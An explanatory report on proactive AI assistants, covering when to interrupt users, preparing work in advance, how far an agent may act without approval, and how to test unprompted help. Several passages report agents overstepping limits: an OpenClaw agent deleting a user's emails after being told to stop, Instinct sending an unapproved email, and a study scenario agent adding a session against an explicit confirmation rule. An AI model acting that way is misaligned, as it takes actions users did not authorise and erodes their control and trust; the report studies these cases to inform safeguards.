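### Unknown costs, overconfidence and too many questions

One objection is that nobody knows how much time a mistake will waste. The 8 minutes in Marta's example are invented, and the same mistake might waste 2 minutes of one person's time and 18 of another's. With a benefit of 2 minutes, the threshold for acting rather than doing nothing would be 50% for the first person and 90% for the second. In *Who's Asking For Help?*, Hui and Boutilier (2006) say that software has to treat people's preferences for interaction as uncertain, as well as their needs.

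LookOut let users enter the utilities themselves or set two thresholds, one for asking and one for acting. Users who move Lumière's slider until the interruptions feel tolerable choose a ratio of harm to benefit without having to specify either.

An agent can also learn its threshold for offering help, for example by raising it after each refusal and lowering it whenever the user requests help that the agent had considered and withheld. Someone still has to decide how far each response moves the threshold, which requires judging how bad an unwanted offer is compared with a missed chance to help. But the agent does become less ready to offer help after repeated refusals, which would have reduced Microsoft Office's repeated offers to help users write letters.

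The harder problem is that the agent sees only part of the results. Tang and colleagues point out that it can observe a refusal after a bad suggestion, but when it stays silent it usually can't tell whether the user needed help. LookOut partly solved this by recording a message as one for which help was relevant if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it. This works for tasks that people remember to do themselves, but it wouldn't work for a clash that Marta never notices, which is where unprompted help is most valuable. Tang and colleagues suggest randomizing some interventions, where it is safe and ethical, to find out what difference they make.

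Users' acceptance of advice can also be a misleading sign of its quality. In the Lumière studies, users followed bad advice, so software that learned from their behavior would have counted that advice as good.

Another objection is that the rule works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 95% of the time when it is 95% sure. Suppose Marta's assistant is 95% sure but such guesses are right only 80% of the time. It will act when it should have asked, and she will lose 1.1 minutes on average. If it is 80% sure and such guesses are right 95% of the time, it will ask when it should have acted, and she will lose only 0.1 minutes. When overconfidence loses this much more time than underconfidence, an agent without a track record should treat its own confidence as too high.

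Developers can check calibration by comparing the agent's past confidence with how often it was right, then correct its confidence scores. This takes a fair number of cases, because over twenty confident actions, an assistant that is right 95% of the time makes one mistake on average and one that is right 80% of the time makes only four. A correction can stop working when the user changes jobs or the agent gets a new model.

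The rule also applies to each interruption separately, although small interruptions add up. The assistant that asked 13 questions a day met the rule each time but saved Marta only 30 seconds a day. If each question took up just over two seconds more of her time than the designer assumed, that gain would disappear. People may also resent later questions more than earlier ones.

One response, proposed in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, is to cap the number of questions per task and also penalize each question, with a larger penalty if it is hard to read or not worth asking. In the paper's example, two agents each ask one question under a limit of two, so a simple count would treat them as equal, even though one of the questions takes less of the user's attention.

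Tang and colleagues set budgets over a longer period and convert them into a penalty that the agent counts against every interruption. If Marta's assistant counted an extra half a minute against each question, asking would score as a gain of 1 minute when she wanted the change and a loss of 1 minute when she didn't, so the threshold for asking would rise from 25% to 50%. A penalty seems better than a strict daily cap for an assistant that works all day. An assistant that had used up its cap by lunchtime could not ask Marta about the clash at two o'clock, however likely it was that she needed to know.

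## Choosing when to work and when to interrupt

Marta would want to hear about Thursday's clash, but two o'clock may be a bad time to tell her. Her assistant has to choose when to do the work and when to show her the result. At two, it could look up the dentist's open appointments and either message her right away or hold the message until she leaves work at five. Or it could search overnight and put the options in her morning summary.

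Doing the work takes computing power, and sometimes a usage allowance or a machine that the user needs for something else, while showing the result takes the user's attention. The expected-utility rule weighs an interruption against its benefit, but a message may be worth preparing even when it isn't worth an interruption. An agent that makes one decision for both will drop useful work because the user is busy, or interrupt the user just because the work is finished.

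### Four ways to time an interruption

*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) tested four ways to time interruptions. Thirty-six volunteers played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. Each jumper had to bounce at three different spots, and 59 jumped in each trial of four and a half minutes. During each trial, 80 matching tasks also appeared at unpredictable moments. In each task, the player had to pick which of two colored shapes matched a third in color or in shape. The task covered the whole game, which kept running underneath.

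| Method | What happened in the experiment | A similar setting for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | A matching task replaced the game as soon as it arrived | A message that fills the screen |
| Negotiated | The screen flashed briefly, and the player opened the task when ready | A silent badge on an icon |
| Mediated | Software held tasks back until few jumpers were on the screen | Software that waits until the user seems free |
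| Scheduled | All waiting tasks appeared together every 25 seconds | A summary at fixed times |

After about an hour of practice, every player used all four methods. Players saved the most jumpers with the negotiated method and the fewest with the scheduled one. The immediate and mediated methods fell in between, with no significant difference between them. In McFarlane's example, out of 118 jumpers in two trials, one player saved 80 without interruptions, 65 with the negotiated method, 46 with each of the immediate and mediated methods, and 39 with the scheduled one.

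Players finished the matching tasks soonest when they were interrupted immediately, but they made more wrong matches and pressed more wrong keys. With the negotiated method, they finished these tasks later because they put off starting them. McFarlane (1999), in *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, an earlier report of the same experiment, adds that players were just procrastinating, not using the extra time to match more carefully. A silent badge is therefore a poor way to tell Marta about an appointment that starts in an hour.

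No method suited everyone. Seventeen players liked the negotiated method best, but five ranked it last. Seven preferred the mediated method, six the immediate and five the scheduled. Players tended to do best with the method they preferred, which is a good argument for letting users choose. Asking new users how well they cope with interruptions would probably not help, since McFarlane found no strong correlation between these self-ratings and performance.

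The scheduled method did poorly largely because of how the game worked. About seven matching tasks piled up in each 25-second interval, and the player had to clear them all while unseen jumpers fell. Most of Marta's work, by contrast, can wait while she reads her morning summary. The mediated method might also do better today, because the software estimated how busy a player was only from the number of jumpers on the screen. An assistant with access to the user's calendar and keyboard activity has more information, but it still needs some sign that the user is free.

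### Natural breaks in a task

One such sign is a breakpoint, a moment between two parts of a task, such as after someone sends an email and before they open the next. In *Understanding Changes in Mental Workload during Execution of Goal-Directed Tasks*, Bailey and Iqbal tested whether people have more attention to spare at these moments. They measured the pupils of people doing computer tasks, because pupils widen as mental workload rises. Their research found that workload falls at the boundaries between subtasks.

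Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, built statistical models to detect breakpoints of three sizes in sequences of tasks that were new to the models. The models detected breakpoints reasonably well but often confused their sizes. In a second study, people were less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications were held until a breakpoint than when they arrived immediately. The best size of breakpoint depended on how relevant the notification was, so the models' confusion of sizes is a limitation.

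Programming has unusually clear breakpoints, because programmers save each finished piece of work with a command called a commit. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day field study that used these breakpoints with professional developers doing their ordinary work in Fleet, a JetBrains code editor. An assistant offered to improve their code after a commit, after a request to the AI that was too vague, and after the developer had declined an edit by the AI. The developer could open the suggestions, dismiss the offer or ignore it.

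The assistant made 229 offers. Developers opened 52% of the 155 that followed a commit, 46% of the 35 that followed a vague request, and only 31% of the 39 that followed a declined edit. They dismissed 62% of that last group. One developer who liked the reviews after commits said that people are "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code" at that point.

These figures fit the research on breakpoints, but Kuo and colleagues varied what the assistant offered as well as when it offered it. After a commit, the assistant offered to review finished work. After a declined edit, it offered more of the kind of help the developer had just turned down. One participant compared this second offer to advertising, and it might have done badly at any moment.

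The rates stayed about the same over the five days, which Kuo and colleagues take as evidence that the offers after commits were not just a novelty. But the number of machines in active use fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth. If the developers who found the offers annoying stopped first, the rates could have stayed level while the group as a whole lost interest.

### Speed gains and disruption

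Two earlier experiments tested proactive assistants on set programming tasks. In *Need Help?* (2025), Chen and colleagues found that an assistant that offered unrequested suggestions could make programmers more productive. Pu and colleagues reported a similar gain in *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), but also found that the assistant disrupted people's work. Drawing on this research, Kuo and colleagues warn that suggestions at regular intervals can break a programmer's concentration, and that people who rely on them too much may end up with code they don't understand and can't easily maintain.

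The field study showed the same conflict between speed and disruption. Two thirds of the 15 developers who answered the final survey said the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% rated them as reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. One developer found it annoying to keep dismissing unneeded suggestions. Another, who said the suggestions had "messed up the code file," had to undo the changes and paste the useful parts in by hand.

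Developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to accept or copy a suggestion after it appeared when the assistant had started the conversation, and 101.4 seconds when they had started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand, but they also point out that the suggestions were of different kinds. Developers got an example to adapt in 42% of the conversations they started, compared with 15% of those the assistant started. Most of the other conversations produced changes that the developer could apply with a click.

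The statistical test doesn't settle the question either, because it is meant for matched pairs, such as the same person's times under two conditions, and the researchers ran it on random samples of 33 conversations of each type.

The comparison also leaves out offers that didn't lead to an accepted or copied suggestion. It covers 33 conversations, while the assistant made 229 offers. If each conversation came from a separate offer, about six offers were left out for every one included. Nobody measured how long those offers took up the developer's attention, including the time needed to get back to the code. Even if the whole 56-second difference was a real saving, a little over nine seconds per omitted offer would cancel it.

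Reports of speed gains and complaints about disruption can both be accurate, because a programmer may finish a task sooner but find the work less pleasant. Timed experiments also end before anyone has to maintain the code, so they don't measure later effects on maintenance. To find out whether a particular interruption did more good than harm, researchers need to know what would have happened without it.

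### Randomizing the moment of a prompt

Mobile health researchers use micro-randomized trials to test whether and when prompts work. The app randomly decides whether to send a prompt at each decision point, such as five set times a day, whereas an ordinary trial assigns each person to a treatment or comparison group only once. Researchers then compare what people do shortly after decision points with and without a prompt. Each person contributes many comparisons, so the trial can also test whether prompts work better at certain times of day and whether people get tired of them.

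Klasnja and colleagues (2019) ran such a trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk. Up to five times a day for six weeks, the app randomized whether to send each of 44 adults a suggestion. In the half hour after a suggestion, people took about 14% more steps on average than when the app sent none, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The increase was about 66% at the start of the trial and shrank over the following weeks, so a five-day study would have missed most of the decline.

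The same method could separate the effect of timing from the effect of content in a programming assistant. The assistant would prepare a suggestion, then choose at random whether to show it immediately, after the next commit or not at all. Deciding what to measure afterwards is harder, because general assistants lack the kind of agreed outcome that An described in mobile health. An app meant to increase walking can use the phone's automatic step count, which is available within half an hour. But a warning about Thursday's clash doesn't help Marta until Thursday, and then only if she wouldn't have noticed the clash anyway, while the benefit of a $300 refund is measured in dollars.

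For a narrower assistant, such as one that manages a calendar, a usable outcome might be whether two appointments still overlap an hour before the first begins. Withholding warnings at random would make some people miss things that matter to them, so it would be better to randomize only whether a warning is sent at once or held until the next break. Such a trial would measure the effect of the delay, but not whether the warnings are worth having.

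### Working before the user asks

An agent that holds back its results can use the waiting time to prepare more. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sleep-time Compute* by splitting mathematics problems into a description and a question. The model received the description first and wrote down what it could infer from it. It then received the question along with its notes.

One of their problems describes a game in which Alice and Bob take turns removing either one or four tokens from a stack, with Alice going first. Whoever takes the last token wins. The question is how many stack sizes up to 2,024 let Bob force a win. Before receiving the question, a model can work out that Bob can force a win only when the stack size leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by five. Answering then takes only a quick count, which gives 809.

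Models that prepared this way reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the computing after the question arrived. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on one set of problems and 18% on a harder set. The gains were largest when the question was easy to predict from the description. When the models had plenty of time to think after the question, preparation sometimes made them slightly worse, perhaps because the notes contained irrelevant material. Similarly, agents that prepared by exploring a collection of code saved up to about a third of the later computing on tight budgets, but on generous budgets the agents that hadn't prepared did better. The prepared agents tended to edit too many files.

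Preparation moves computing earlier but doesn't always reduce the total. Lin and colleagues report that it cut the average cost per question by a factor of 2.5 when there were ten questions about the same description. They also counted each token generated while the user waits as ten times as expensive as one generated in idle time, because fast answers cost more to compute.

Suppose an answer takes 1,000 tokens without preparation and 200 with it, and the preparation takes 5,000. If tokens used while the user waits cost ten times as much as idle tokens, each question saves the equivalent of 8,000 idle tokens, so preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a single question is above 62.5%. If all tokens cost the same, each question saves only 800, and the agent needs seven questions to come out ahead. Even with fewer questions, the faster answers may be worth the extra cost.

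### Predicting what to prepare

In those experiments, the model had advance notice that a question about the description was coming. A personal assistant usually has to guess what the user will need next. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents ProAct, an agent that makes such guesses. In the paper's example, a user schedules a project review for ten o'clock the next morning. After replying, the agent uses the conversation and its memory to predict that the user will need slides, a summary of the project's risks and an agenda. It scores each prediction for its relevance to the user, how little information the agent already has, how much the work would add and whether the timing is right. It then researches only the predictions that score high enough.

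ProAct decides separately what to do with the results of its work. It can send them to the user at once, save them for a later reply, or store them in its memory without mentioning them. If it saves a summary of a project's risks and the user never asks about them, the summary uses some computing time but doesn't interrupt the user.

Hu and colleagues tested ProAct in 200 invented scenarios, with a language model playing the user. In one, a 23-year-old who has just received a first paycheck asks how much the employer adds to retirement savings. The next question, how to enroll, is fairly predictable, and the simulated user skips it if the agent has already explained how. They compared ProAct with an agent that only responded to requests and with one that worked during idle time without predicting needs.

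| | Requests only | Idle work without predictions | Idle work on predicted needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns until all essential needs were met | 8.11 | 8.04 | 6.91 |
| Turns in which the user had to ask | 9.14 | 9.04 | 8.08 |
| Claims without support in the facts | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Extra tokens per scenario | 0 | 69,800 | 111,800 |

Idle work was of little use without predictions, consuming about 700,000 tokens for every question it saved the user. With predictions, it used about 105,000, or roughly five runs of the size assumed earlier for a half-hourly check. That could be worthwhile for a busy lawyer but not for somebody asking about a savings account. In a smaller test on 50 scenarios, raising the search budget from 4 to 16 increased the share of needs that ProAct anticipated from 25% to 43%, but the number of questions the user had to ask leveled off.

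Some of the gain may have little to do with idle time. Hu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with instructions adapted from Lu and colleagues' work on predicting which offers people accept. That agent anticipated 32 of 1,572 predictable needs, while ProAct anticipated 703. Yet it met all the essential needs in 7.15 turns, achieving about 80% of ProAct's reduction in turns. It could see the user's profile and all the relevant facts from the start, which may partly explain why it needed so few turns. Still, an agent that gives fuller answers when asked might save a user nearly as many turns as one that works between conversations.

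The test also favored preparation. Hu and colleagues built chains of predictable needs into the scenarios, but real users change the subject. The measure of effort counted the user's questions but not the time spent reading unrequested answers. The researchers describe the results as controlled evidence and say that a real product would need user controls and limits on how often it runs.

### Would people rather wait?

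Oh and colleagues asked people about timing in a study that also covered trust. Their 30 participants were students and working professionals who knew language models well, and 26 of them had used agents. Each read 14 scenarios and answered as if they were the user. In the three scenarios about timing, the agent and the user needed the same limited resource: a shared set of processors, an allowance for an AI service, or a laptop's computing power.

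In one scenario, a user has 10 points left on an AI service and needs 8 of them to finish a job application. The agent could immediately use 6 points to write up the user's work history for the next application, but the user would then have to finish the current one by hand. Or it could wait until the allowance renews, do the work between 11:30 p.m. and 12:30 a.m., and have it ready at 7 a.m.

Participants accepted the immediate help in only 26.7% of their answers, even though the work was correct. When the agent did the same correct work overnight, acceptance rose by 67.7 percentage points, to about 94%. Participants also accepted overnight work in 97.8% of their answers when it contained mistakes they had to correct the next day. This doesn't show that they value good timing over good work, because their alternative was to produce the material themselves, and most people would rather correct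 a draft than start from nothing.

Even this large difference is better evidence about shared resources than about interruptions. Most people probably refused the immediate option because it took away something the user needed that evening. The result suggests that an agent should check what its work will use up before it starts. In the researchers' simulations, most agents did badly at postponing work that would use up something the user needed.

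Another question removed the conflict by making the immediate help take only ten minutes to review, use nothing the user needed and endanger no deadline. Participants still preferred the overnight version in 64.4% of their answers. This is better evidence that people want to protect their concentration, but the majority is modest and the study is small. The 90 answers came from 30 people, and if each person had answered all three scenarios alike, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 17 percentage points.

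One of the participants who wanted help immediately pointed out that a user who is present can correct the agent before it goes far in the wrong direction. An agent can give the user some of that chance without a ten-minute review by asking one short question during the day and doing the rest of the work at night. For example, Marta's assistant could ask at the end of lunch whether Friday would suit her for the dentist, then have a list of free appointments ready by seven the next morning.

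All of these answers come from people who read about an interruption rather than experiencing one while working. They also knew in each scenario what the agent would produce and how long it would take to check, which a real user doesn't know until she opens the message.

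## Setting how far the agent may go without approval

Marta's assistant can identify a real need, choose a good moment and still do too much. Oh and colleagues distinguish three intervention depths. An agent can prepare, by gathering or organizing material without showing it to the user or changing anything. It can suggest, by presenting its work for the user to review. Or it can execute, by acting without further confirmation.

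Suppose Marta has asked her assistant to monitor the household bills, and her internet provider announces that her price will rise from $60 to $75 a month. If the assistant prepares, it looks up when her contract ends, collects three competing offers and saves the comparison, which Marta sees only if she asks about the bill. If it suggests, it sends her the comparison with a half-completed order for the cheapest offer and waits for her approval. If it executes, it places the order, cancels the old contract and tells her afterwards.

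Most of the work is the same in all three cases, because the assistant has to read the contract and compare the offers before it can switch. A suggestion would give Marta most of the benefit and take her only a minute or two to read. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* makes the same distinction between letting AI find a better deal on an internet bill and letting it sign up with a new provider.

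### Choosing a depth

The choice mostly depends on whether the user can undo the action, how much harm a mistake would do, who else the action would affect, and what the user has said about it. One task can include actions that need different depths. The table shows this for the internet bill, with an invented $200 fee for leaving a contract early.

| Action | Can Marta undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Other people affected | Ask Marta first? |
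|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare public offers | Nothing to undo | Some computing power | None | No |
| Ask the provider to keep the old price | No, but it commits her to nothing | An awkward conversation | The provider's staff | The first time |
| Accept a discount with a 12-month commitment | Only by paying $200 | A year on a poor plan | The household | Yes |
| Switch providers | Slowly, and perhaps not at the old price | $200 and a few days offline | The household | Yes |

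An action isn't really reversible if undoing it leaves the user worse off than before. Marta could probably return to her old provider, but she would pay the new price because her $60 contract would be gone. Somebody also has to notice the mistake in time. A wrong calendar entry for Thursday's concert is easy to correct, but doing so on Friday is useless.

The cost of a mistake matters relative to the cost of waiting for approval, which is usually tiny for a bill. An extra $15 a month is 50 cents a day, so if Marta takes a week to answer, she loses $3.50. Leaving aside her reading time, switching without approval would save her $3.50 if the switch is right and lose her $200 if it is wrong, so it would be worthwhile only if the assistant was wrong less than about 1.7% of the time.

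The calculation changes if the cheaper offer expires at midnight and no other is likely to come along. Waiting could then lose her $180 over a year, and switching would look better on average even if the assistant was wrong 45% of the time. But this leaves out Marta's husband, who may need the connection to meet a work deadline. Marta can accept the risk of two days offline for herself, but he hasn't agreed to it, and an assistant that works from her accounts may not know about the deadline.

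The user's preferences also differ from task to task. In an example from Oh and colleagues, a software developer lets an agent edit test code freely but wants to review any change to the application. If repeated errors lead the developer to start reviewing the test edits too, the agent should take this as a sign of reduced trust.

In *Proactive Behavior of a Personal Assistive Agent* (2007), Karen Myers and Neil Yorke-Smith, who were working on an assistant for office tasks, wrote that proactive behavior should be valuable, pertinent, competent, unobtrusive, transparent, controllable, deferent, anticipatory and safe. They judged value and safety by the user's opinion. By that standard, an assistant can't justify a switch just by calculating that Marta will save money.

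### Why one setting for every task fails

The simplest control is a single setting that makes the assistant ask for approval either before every action or never. Marta would have to approve even opening a price-comparison site if it always asked, while an assistant that never asked could sign a new contract before she knew about it.

The strict setting also tends to turn into the loose one, because frequent requests can lead people to give an agent more authority than they would have if it had asked less often. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that a sizable minority of internal users of its coding agent, Codex, had allowed every command that begins with "python". Python is a programming language, so this permission covers almost anything the agent can write a program to do, including deleting files. OpenAI adds that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences,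 because they lack expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both.

In its own use of Codex, OpenAI aims to let developers move quickly on low-risk actions and to make higher-risk actions explicit. Adwave's *Approvals by construction* describes a more detailed scheme for an agent that manages advertising and email:

- The agent can read anything it has access to without asking.
- It can also make low-risk changes, such as drafting an email, and the system logs them.
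- It can send an email or change an advertising budget only with the user's approval or under a policy that the user wrote beforehand.
- Spending money, deleting data and other irreversible actions always need a person's approval, and no setting removes this requirement.

The last rule protects users from their own impatience, which seems sensible given the example of the Python commands. But the categories overlap. Adwave's example policy allows budget increases under $50 a day. An increase of $49 a day would commit the user to almost $1,500 a month, yet it counts as a budget change and not as spending money. Fixed categories also put an email to Marta's sister under the same rule as an email to her lawyer.

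Adwave enforces these rules at the only network connection out of the agent's workspace, so they don't depend on the model following them. Lambert (2026), who built a personal assistant with permission to change some private records, supports this approach in the blog post *Ensuring proper AI security controls*. Lambert argues that a model shouldn't be relied on to enforce its own limits. One of the post's examples is an OpenClaw agent that kept deleting emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, after Yue told it to stop.

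In simulations by Oh and colleagues, models often chose a different depth from the one the simulated user preferred. The best model, Claude Opus 5, matched the preference 52.4% of the time, and the others matched it 39% to 51% of the time. Random guessing among the three depths would match a third of the time. More reasoning improved GPT-5.6 Sol's work but not its trust scores. These are not the newest models, but the results are a good reason for users to set the depth of consequential actions themselves, even though letting the model choose would be more convenient.

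### What overstepping does to trust

The scenario study by Oh and colleagues, described earlier for its results on timing, also measured trust. Participants read logs of a simulated week with an agent and rated their trust on a five-point scale at Days 2, 4 and 7. In one log, a user taking a language class tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session or reminder. On Day 2, the agent proposes a session and adds it only after the user agrees. On Day 4, it adds another without asking, then tells the user. The session fits the calendar and covers the right phrases.

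Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent exceeded the user's preferred depth after respecting it, but rose by only 1.27 points when an agent returned to that depth after exceeding it. In the sequence where the agent respected the preference, exceeded it and then respected it again, mean trust began at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43. The outcomes were correct throughout, and participants rated the final intervention itself as appropriate, at 4.71 out of 5. One participant saw no major harm but said "my trust declined because it handled things differently from what was requested."

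Deleting an unwanted review session takes seconds, so an undo button evidently doesn't make up for skipping an approval the user asked for. The slow recovery is reasonable because, after Day 4, the user knows that the agent sometimes ignores the rule, and one more day of following it is weak evidence that it always will.

The agent in this log broke an explicit instruction that the user had repeated the day before. An agent that misjudges an unstated preference might lose less trust. Participants also read about a whole week in one sitting, so the study can't show whether people forgive a harmless calendar entry after a month of good work. The evidence is clearer that people prefer agents that keep to their limits. When the quality of the work was the same, participants chose the agent that respected the user's preferred depth in 88.3% of comparisons.

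Developers could train agents to take users' trust into account. *Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Kraus et al., 2023) describes an agent that chose between staying silent, notifying the user, making a suggestion and intervening. Its training rewarded both progress on the task and the user's estimated trust. Kraus and colleagues concluded that including trust made cooperation more successful. The result depends on how well the software estimates trust, because users rarely state it. An agent might mistake a user's silence for confidence in its work when the user has stopped reading its messages.

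### The controls in dots and a rival's lapse

According to *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026), a new dot can access only its own cloud computer and asks for access to other tools as tasks require them. The user can also let it work on a Mac, but only one Mac at a time and only while the ChatGPT app is open there. Background research is read-only, so a dot could discover the price rise and compare offers overnight but couldn't switch Marta's provider.

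For other work, OpenAI lets users set preferences through Custom Rules. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* lists action review and approvals among the controls. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that dots can complete some steps themselves but ask for approval before sensitive actions. The separate check before a dot acts is a further safeguard.

Users differ on which actions are sensitive. The student in the language class cared about calendar entries, which many people would happily leave to an agent. With OpenAI's agents for teams, released in April, a team can require approval for steps such as editing a spreadsheet, sending an email or adding a calendar event (OpenAI, *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, 2026).

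A separate reviewer can also miss this kind of overstepping if it isn't given the user's rule. In Codex, a second agent reviews requests to go beyond the usual limits, checking the user's intent, the surroundings, the security policy and the likely impact. A reviewer that checked only the impact would have let the agent add the review session, because the session did no harm.

Instinct, the assistant that messages new users with suggestions, sent an "innocuous" email for the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton without approval, according to her account, relayed in The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026). By contrast, the dot that prepared a forgotten invoice waited for its user before sending it. These examples don't show how often either product asks or oversteps, because the complaint about Instinct is an anecdote and OpenAI chose the invoice example for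 its own publicity.

### Asking too often or too little

Early reviewers of dots had different experiences with permissions. Voorhees found that the requests for access "felt natural" rather than annoying. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, had "frequent issues with permissions and dropped messages" and advised most readers to wait a week or two before trying a dot. Some of those issues may have been software faults, but an agent that asks again because it lost an approval is as tiresome as one designed to ask too often.

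Shipper still used the dot a lot. While Shipper was rescheduling a flight, the dot warned that the new time clashed with an unread meeting request. The warning needed access to messages but no authority to change anything, which is a good argument for starting with suggestions and adding authority later.

OpenAI trained an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, to ask for confirmation before actions that affect the world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that it did so in 91% of relevant cases. For the most serious actions, the rates were 100% for financial transactions and for changes to who can open a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

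At 91%, an agent that took ten such actions a week would skip a confirmation about once a week. OpenAI considers the figure an underestimate because the test counted some correct behavior as failure. The measure also doesn't count unnecessary requests, which is a larger limitation. An agent that asked for confirmation before every click would score 100%, but its users would end up approving everything without reading it.

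ChatGPT agent also had a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email and banking, which paused work when the user became inactive or left the conversation. An agent that works while its user sleeps can't rely on this, but it can avoid many interruptions by finishing everything that needs no approval and then asking once. For the internet bill, Marta could receive one message in the morning with the recommended offer, contract length and exit fee, instead of six requests during the night.

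When an agent groups its requests, the user may approve a long message without noticing the serious item in it. An approval should cover exactly what the user saw. In the language class log, the agent showed the date and time of the session and of the reminder, then used exactly those. If the provider's price changed between Marta's approval and the order, the assistant should ask her again.

### What developers tell their models about unrequested action

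Settings can't cover every action, so developers also give their models general rules. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, says that waiting for people can take a lot of time on long autonomous tasks. Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to avoid this delay, such as asking a question and continuing with other work, or making choices that people can reverse. But the moment before a potentially destructive action is when "pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the cost." If Claude declines part of a request, it shouldn't do something "other than what was originally requested unless explicitly asked."

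OpenAI's Model Spec, which gained rules for agents in September 2025, puts more weight on agreeing on limits beforehand. It says the user and the assistant should share an understanding of the assistant's "scope of autonomy", including which intermediate goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. Side effects are any changes the work causes besides the intended result, such as money spent or information shared.

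Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, is the strictest about when a model must leave a task unfinished. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and task completion, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

If the cheap internet offer expires at midnight and Marta is asleep, all three documents imply that the assistant should let it go, because signing a year's contract is hard to reverse and outside anything she has agreed to. The documents differ more over small steps. For example, Marta has neither allowed nor forbidden the assistant to ask the provider's chat service whether a discount is available. Under Anthropic's approach, the assistant could judge that asking the provider is harmless. Under OpenAI's,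 the decision depends on whether "keep an eye on the bills" implies permission to contact the provider. Microsoft's ranking would favor asking Marta if there was any doubt about her control.

OpenAI's approach gives users the clearest idea of what to expect, but it works only if somebody defines the scope properly, and most people will not write a contract for their assistant. Anthropic's approach needs less preparation but relies more on the model's judgement, which is a weakness while models match users' preferred depth only about half the time. Microsoft's approach will sometimes leave useful work undone.

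None of this wording fits a periodic check perfectly. Anthropic's phrase "originally requested" refers to a request, but a periodic check may have only a general goal. The assistant can usually prepare material safely in that situation, but it should treat the absence of a request as a reason to ask before going further.

### When standing instructions go stale

Users approve many actions months before the agent takes them. Suppose Marta tells her agent to "switch the internet provider if you can save more than $10 a month." This standing instruction saves her a decision each time, but it stays in force when her reasons have changed. It made sense when nobody in her house worked from home. After her husband takes a job with daily video calls, two days offline during a switch would cancel out a year's savings.

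An instruction can also come to authorize more than the user intended. When an assistant can only read email, "Deal with the internet bill" can only mean "tell me about it." The same instruction authorizes much more once the assistant has a browser and a payment card. Whenever an agent gains a tool, somebody should review the existing instructions that could now lead to new kinds of action.

The opposite problem is that an instruction disappears. Lambert points out that a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness may compress earlier parts of a long conversation. A later remark may also seem to contradict the original rule. The harness should therefore store an instruction like the one Marta typed in March, "Never sign a contract without me", as a dated setting rather than keep it only in the conversation.

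Expiry dates limit how long an outdated instruction can do damage. Hacohen (2026), in *Your startup's security policies are concerning*, describes how the software company Svix gives employees temporary access when that is all they need. Emergency access also has a time limit and alerts the team. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly calls for agents to have a "shutdown timer" or an equivalent, so that work ends or the user reconfirms it at intervals.

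When an instruction expires, the agent should continue the task but do less without approval, so that useful work doesn't end because someone forgot to renew the instruction. It would still tell Marta about the price rise and prepare the comparison, but would need approval to switch providers.

Spending limits need a total as well as a maximum for each purchase. With only a limit of $20 per purchase, an agent that runs every half hour and buys one thing each time could spend $960 a day. A monthly limit of $40 would prevent this. The limit should also count future commitments. A one-year contract at $75 a month with a free first month costs nothing today, but the remaining eleven months cost $825.

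Asking the user to renew consent is the most reliable remedy if the request gives them something to judge. "Allow your assistant to continue managing bills?" encourages users to say yes automatically. A better request would list what the assistant did under the instruction in the past three months, what it spent and what has changed since Marta last agreed. If she had ten standing instructions and renewed each one every three months, she would get 40 requests a year, fewer than one a week. The assistant should also ask early when the price, the provider's terms or its own tools change, because those changes can happen well before the next renewal.

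The agent also has to stop using a person's data when they withdraw consent. The AI Downside reports that Instinct was still showing one tester material from their inbox hours after the tester had revoked its access. Revoking access stops an agent from fetching new messages, but doesn't delete the copies the agent has already made. If Marta disconnects her email, the harness should also delete the stored messages and cancel any scheduled jobs that use them.

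## Testing whether unprompted help is useful

Most tests of AI agents measure whether the agent finishes an assigned task. An assistant that starts its own work needs a different kind of test because it has no assigned task and the right choice is often to do nothing.

### What a test has to contain

A team that wanted to turn Marta's week into a test would need five things.

| Ingredient | In Marta's case | What a test without it would miss |
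|---|---|---|
| A need that nobody states | Two appointments clash, and no message mentions it | Whether the agent can find a problem by itself |
| Distracting events | Newsletters, a lost scarf, a cancelled bake sale | Whether it can tell what matters |
| Moments when a no-op (doing nothing) is right | Her husband has already moved the dentist | Agents that speak up every time |
| A clock | A warning about Thursday is useless on Friday | Help that comes too early or too late |
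| Consequences that last into later days | After three useless messages, she mutes the assistant and misses the fourth | The damage that builds up from small interruptions |

Researchers compare models on standard sets of test tasks called benchmarks. Most benchmarks for unprompted help leave out at least one of these ingredients.

### Precision, recall and false alarms

Suppose the team picks 20 moments from Marta's week and she needed help at 5 of them. The assistant speaks up 8 times.

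| | Marta needed help | Marta didn't need help |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant spoke up | 4 | 4 |
| Assistant did nothing | 1 | 11 |

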